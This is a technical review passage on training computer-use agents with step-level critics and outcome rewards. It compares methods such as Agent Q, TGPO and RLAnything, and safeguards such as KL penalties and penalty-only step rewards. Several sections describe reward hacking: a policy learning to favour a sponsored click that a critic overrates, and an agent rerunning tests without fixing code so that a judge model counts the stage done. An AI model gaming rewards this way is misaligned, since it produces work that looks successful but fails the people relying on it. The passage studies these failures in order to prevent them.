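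The experiment's conditions made collapse more likely. Competition problems are very hard for such a small policy, so it had few correct solutions to reinforce, and there was no outcome reward to counteract the critic's mistakes. A web agent that already completes a third of its tasks and also receives a reward for finishing would be less likely to collapse in this way. But a developer could not have predicted from the fixed tests which critics would fail, or how.

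Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey work on mathematics, code and similar reasoning tasks in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They conclude that step critics often beat critics of whole answers for selection or search at inference time, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where a reward for the outcome can do better. They suggest that step scores are noisier because few step-level labels exist, and that training exploits the noise. This is the best support in the literature for the view that a step critic is more reliable in search than in training, but the evidence comes from models that write text. The one direct comparison on complete phone tasks, by Chen and colleagues, found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

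## Training on actions the critic has selected, and keeping the critic current

A developer can also have the agent search with the critic, then train the policy to prefer the actions that did best. The trained agent keeps some of the benefit of search without having to search on every task, but it also learns the critic's mistakes. Developers can reduce the effect of those mistakes by retraining the critic as the policy changes, or by capping how much each step score can add to the reward.

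### From a search tree to preference pairs

An early example for web agents is *Agent Q* (2024), by Putta and colleagues. It collects training data with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of finished attempts as well as a critic's scores. At each page, the policy proposes several actions, and the search picks one by a rule that favours high values and rarely tried actions. The agent then continues to the end of the task, and the result updates the value of every action along the way. A language model that stays frozen during training also scores the proposals. The value of an action combines both sources:

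value = α × (success rate of attempts through the action) + (1 − α) × (critic's score)

If the values of two actions on the same page differ by more than a threshold, they become a preference pair. DPO then trains the policy on the pairs by minimising

−log σ(β × Δ), with Δ = log[π(a_w)/π_ref(a_w)] − log[π(a_l)/π_ref(a_l)]

In this loss, a_w is the preferred action, a_l the rejected one, π the policy in training, π_ref a fixed reference policy and σ the logistic function. Training raises the probability of a_w relative to a_l, and the effect weakens as the gap Δ grows. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.05 when β × Δ reaches 3.

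In the backpack task, suppose setting the filter led to success in six of eight attempts, and opening the first product in one of four. If the critic scores the two actions 0.5 and 0.8 and α is 0.5, their values are 0.625 and 0.525, so setting the filter is the preferred action in the pair. If the critic had scored them 0.4 and 1, opening the product would be preferred, even though setting the filter led to success three times as often.

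Putta and colleagues tested the method on restaurant bookings on OpenTable, starting from Llama-3-70B:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.6% |
| Trained to imitate successful attempts | 67.2% |
| DPO with only final outcomes | 71.8% |
| Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Agent Q, with tree search at inference too | 95.4% |

Imitating successful attempts, which needs no step critic, accounts for about three quarters of the gain from training. Search still helped after training, removing three quarters of the trained policy's remaining failures. These results cover only one kind of task on one website, and a model, GPT-4V, judged success. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, training and search together raised another model's success rate from 28.6% to 50.5%, compared with a human average of 50.0%.

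#### TGPO: building the tree afterwards

*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids live search by having the agent attempt each task several times and merging the recordings into a tree. Two pages become one node if their web addresses match and either their screenshots are identical or the agent took the same actions after the address last changed.

Merging resolves contradictory labels. If two attempts sort by price but only one goes on to succeed, labelling each step by its attempt's outcome marks the same click as both right and wrong. Such conflicts affected 39% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in the other.

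Each action then earns

R = accuracy + format + redundancy + α × subgoal, with α between 2 and 5

A vision-language model gives one point for accuracy if the action changed the page as expected. A valid command earns another point, and returning to an earlier page loses one. The subgoal term is the length of the shortest route divided by the sum of the steps taken so far and the fewest steps still needed. If the shortest route is six steps and the agent's third step is a filter click that leaves it three steps from the goal, the term is 6/(3 + 3) = 1. If the third step instead opens the wrong product and leaves the agent six steps from the goal, the term is 6/(3 + 6) = 0.67. When the subgoal term is multiplied by α = 3, the two actions earn totals of 5 and 4 points if both are valid and change the page as expected.

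TGPO turns such differences into preference pairs and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the difference in reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that page. This weight is supposed to focus training on important decisions, but dividing by the standard deviation largely prevents that. When a page has two actions, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their rewards, so the weight is 2 whether the rewards differ by 0.1 or by 5.

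The tests used Qwen3-14B as the policy on 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks on real websites, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 50 Taobao shopping tasks. KTO is a method related to DPO that learns from single actions labelled good or bad.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web | Taobao tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 36.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.8% | 70.3% |
| KTO, outcome labels | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| KTO, labels from the tree | 34.4% | 77.6% |
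| DPO, pairs from the tree | 34.0% | 72.1% |
| TGPO | 38.4% | 78.6% |

The clearest evidence that the tree helps is the comparison between the two KTO versions, in which it added 7.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and 4.7 on Taobao. TGPO beat DPO by 4.4 points on Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 12 if the results are independent. On Taobao, supervised fine-tuning alone produced 34 of the 42 points gained. The paper doesn't state how success was judged.

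### What repeated rounds do to the critic's mistakes

Preference pairs can only compare actions that the agent tried. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a small policy proposed nine actions at each step, and on 37% of steps none of them was right. Training on pairs from those steps would at best teach the policy to prefer one wrong action to another.

The critic's wrong choices also become training labels. In the Web-Shepherd study, a GPT-4o agent completed fewer tasks when GPT-4o-mini chose its actions, though the drop was within sampling error. Training on the choices of a critic that lowers performance would make the policy itself worse.

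Repeating the cycle helps with the first problem, because the trained policy proposes good actions that used to be rare. It does the same for bad actions that the critic overrates. Take the sponsored product that the policy clicks 2% of the time and the critic always scores highest. If each round picks the best of five samples and the policy learns to imitate the choice perfectly, the click becomes more common as follows:

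| Rounds of search and training | Probability of the bad click |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 39.7% |
| 3 | 92.0% |

Three rounds have the same effect as one choice among 125 samples. Real training imitates less perfectly, so the growth would be slower.

Information about the outcome can interrupt this growth. If the sponsored click makes attempts fail, Agent Q's success rates lower the click's value even if the critic scores it highly. Some methods use no critic. *WebGym* (2026) repeatedly trains a browser agent on only its successful attempts, with a single yes-or-no reward at the end of each attempt. Success on its test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9%.

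*MagicGUI-RMS* (2026) uses the same reward models to correct the agent while it works on a range of graphical interfaces and to select training data. The system repeatedly filters trajectories and retrains on those the models rate highly. An error that the models miss both times enters the training data, so the filtering needs a check that is independent of them.

### Retraining the critic while the policy trains

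If the critic is frozen during training, the policy moves further and further from the one the critic was tested on. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) retrains the critic on the policy's latest attempts. Its main experiment uses desktop tasks from OSWorld, and both the policy and the critic start as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The critic sees the screenshots before and after an action, so this version could not rerank actions before the agent executes them.

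#### How the two models learn

The critic judges each step three times, with +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The outcome O is also +1 or −1, and the policy's reward for a step is

R = O + λ × (mean of the three judgments)

With the default λ = 1, the reward is between 0 and 2 for a step in a successful attempt and between −2 and 0 for a step in a failed one, so a step from a failed attempt never gets a higher reward than one from a successful attempt, whatever the critic's score. GRPO compares the rewards of steps that have the same step number across eight attempts at a task, even if step five was a filter click in one attempt and a checkout in another.

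The critic also learns by reinforcement learning. Each judgment S is +1 for an approval or −1 for a rejection, and receives a reward of R × S. In a successful attempt, two approvals and one rejection give R = 1.33, so each approval receives +1.33 and the rejection −1.33. In a failed attempt, the same judgments give R = −0.67, so each approval receives −0.67 and the rejection +0.67. The algorithm then standardises these rewards over the three judgments of the same step.

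This procedure has two weaknesses. With λ = 1, the outcome alone determines which side of a split vote gets the higher reward, so the critic learns to reject good clicks in failed attempts. And when all three votes agree, their rewards are equal and the critic learns nothing from that step. If each vote has a 95% chance of approving the sponsored click, all three agree in 86% of cases, and retraining could correct the mistake only in the other 14%. If the critic always approves the click, retraining never corrects the mistake.

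A language model also rewrites tasks, making them harder if the policy succeeds in more than 80% of its attempts and easier if it succeeds in fewer than 20%, for example by adding hints based on the critic's comments.

#### Results with and without each part

The table gives average success rates over three runs. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the critic agreed with the majority of eight votes by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking.

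| Version | Critic's step accuracy | 230 training tasks | 139 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Policy trained, critic fixed | 86.0% | 48.3% | 19.8% |
| Critic retrained as well | 88.7% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Critic retrained and tasks adapted | 91.3% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

The paper describes the 230 tasks as "in-domain" test tasks, but they appear to be the same tasks the policy trained on. The held-out tasks, which use Chrome or several applications, are the better test. The whole system gained 5.2 points on them, or about seven tasks. Of that gain, 3.7 points came from training the policy with a fixed critic and the outcome reward, and 0.2 points came from retraining the critic.

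Retraining helped more in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, where the critic's step accuracy started at only 47.0%. Retraining raised it to 52.4%, and the policy's success rate on held-out games rose from 59.3% to 61.8%.

The rise in the critic's accuracy on OSWorld seems robust. Accuracy also rose when a model from another family, OpenCUA-72B, supplied the labels (83.4% to 89.9%) and when the critic judged attempts by OpenCUA-7B (84.7% to 89.6%). But neither set of attempts came from the trained policy, so these figures don't establish whether the critic stayed accurate on the actions that training had made common.

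Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained a policy on the optimized critic's step scores without any outcome reward, and this policy did better than one trained on outcomes alone. They present this as a way to train without hand-written success checks. But the critic had already learned from those checks, so the result doesn't show that developers could avoid writing them in the first place.

### Limiting what a step score can earn

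A developer can also accept that the critic will make mistakes and limit their influence on the policy.

#### A KL penalty

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a browser agent on a changing series of generated tasks and uses a KL penalty to limit how far its behaviour can drift from one phase to the next. *AutoGLM* (2024), which describes the same method on WebArena, reports an ablation in which this penalty and a filter on replayed attempts were both indispensable for steady improvement over repeated phases. The ablation did not test whether the penalty keeps a policy from exploiting a step critic.

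*RMSWeb* (2026) also uses a "KL brake" to train web agents with 8 and 32 billion parameters on recorded data. Divergence stayed bounded during training, but the step reward came from hand-written matching rules, so there was no learned critic for the agents to exploit.

The penalty's weight also matters. RLAnything uses 0.01, a tenth of the weight at which the sponsored click became dominant in the idealized example. RLAnything's short training run and small learning rate probably restrained its policy more than the penalty did.

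#### An outcome check that the policy cannot influence

A script that inspects the shop's database is harder to fool than a model that reads the agent's account of what it did. With such a check, a developer can set the reward weights so that step scores distinguish only between attempts with the same outcome, as RLAnything does with λ = 1.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue for dropping step scores entirely, because a policy trained on an imperfect proxy moves towards the proxy. They attribute the apparent need for step scores to having too few attempts per task. GRPO learns from a yes-or-no outcome only if a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts is useful with probability

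1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy solves a task 5% of the time, its chance of at least one success is 34% in eight independent attempts and 81% in 32. With larger groups of attempts, a KL penalty and no step rewards, a 14-billion-parameter model completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. Neither AppWorld nor the study's other benchmark, a set of software repairs, involves a browser. For a web agent, moving from eight to 32 attempts would quadruple the browser time per task.

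WebGym's agent improved on browser tasks with an outcome reward alone, and Shang and colleagues' desktop agent improved on Chrome tasks when they added step rewards to OSWorld's scripts. Neither study tested whether the outcome check stopped a policy from exploiting a step critic. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* proposes replacing the critic's judgments with milestones that a program can verify, because phone agents can exploit a judge's biases.

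#### Rewards that only penalize

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) combines a cap on step rewards with penalties for agents that repair software and work in a command-line terminal. The agent first writes a plan, and a model divides the attempt into the plan's stages. Code or a judge model then checks whether each stage met its goal.

The judge model is the weak point. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can rerun the same test several times without fixing anything, and the judge may count the stage as complete. Wang, Friedland and colleagues therefore added a score for single steps that can only be −1 or 0, so an agent can't gain points from it. Fixed rules assign −1 to the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands that only print fixed text, steps without any action, and reruns when nothing has changed.

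The outcome counts as +1 or −1, and a stage's result adds or subtracts 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. These are the resulting rewards for a step:

| Attempt | Stage complete | Stage incomplete | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

The stage results and penalties apply only to groups in which every attempt failed or at least 75% succeeded, where the outcome reward carries little information. In other groups, the policy learns from the outcome alone.

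Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without the penalties. It solved 56.0% of 500 software repairs with them, compared with 49.4% without them and 44.0% before training. The 6.6-point difference has a 95% interval of about 0 to 13 points, if the results are independent. The model's behaviour supports the explanation. Without the penalties, it repeated commands 67% more often than before training, while the version trained with them hardly did so.

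No comparable ablation exists for a browser agent. TGPO deducts a point for returning to an earlier page, but its reported experiments don't isolate the effect of that penalty. A rule for web agents would also need more care than one for terminal commands, because returning to an earlier page may be a pointless loop or the right way to recover after opening the page for the wrong backpack.
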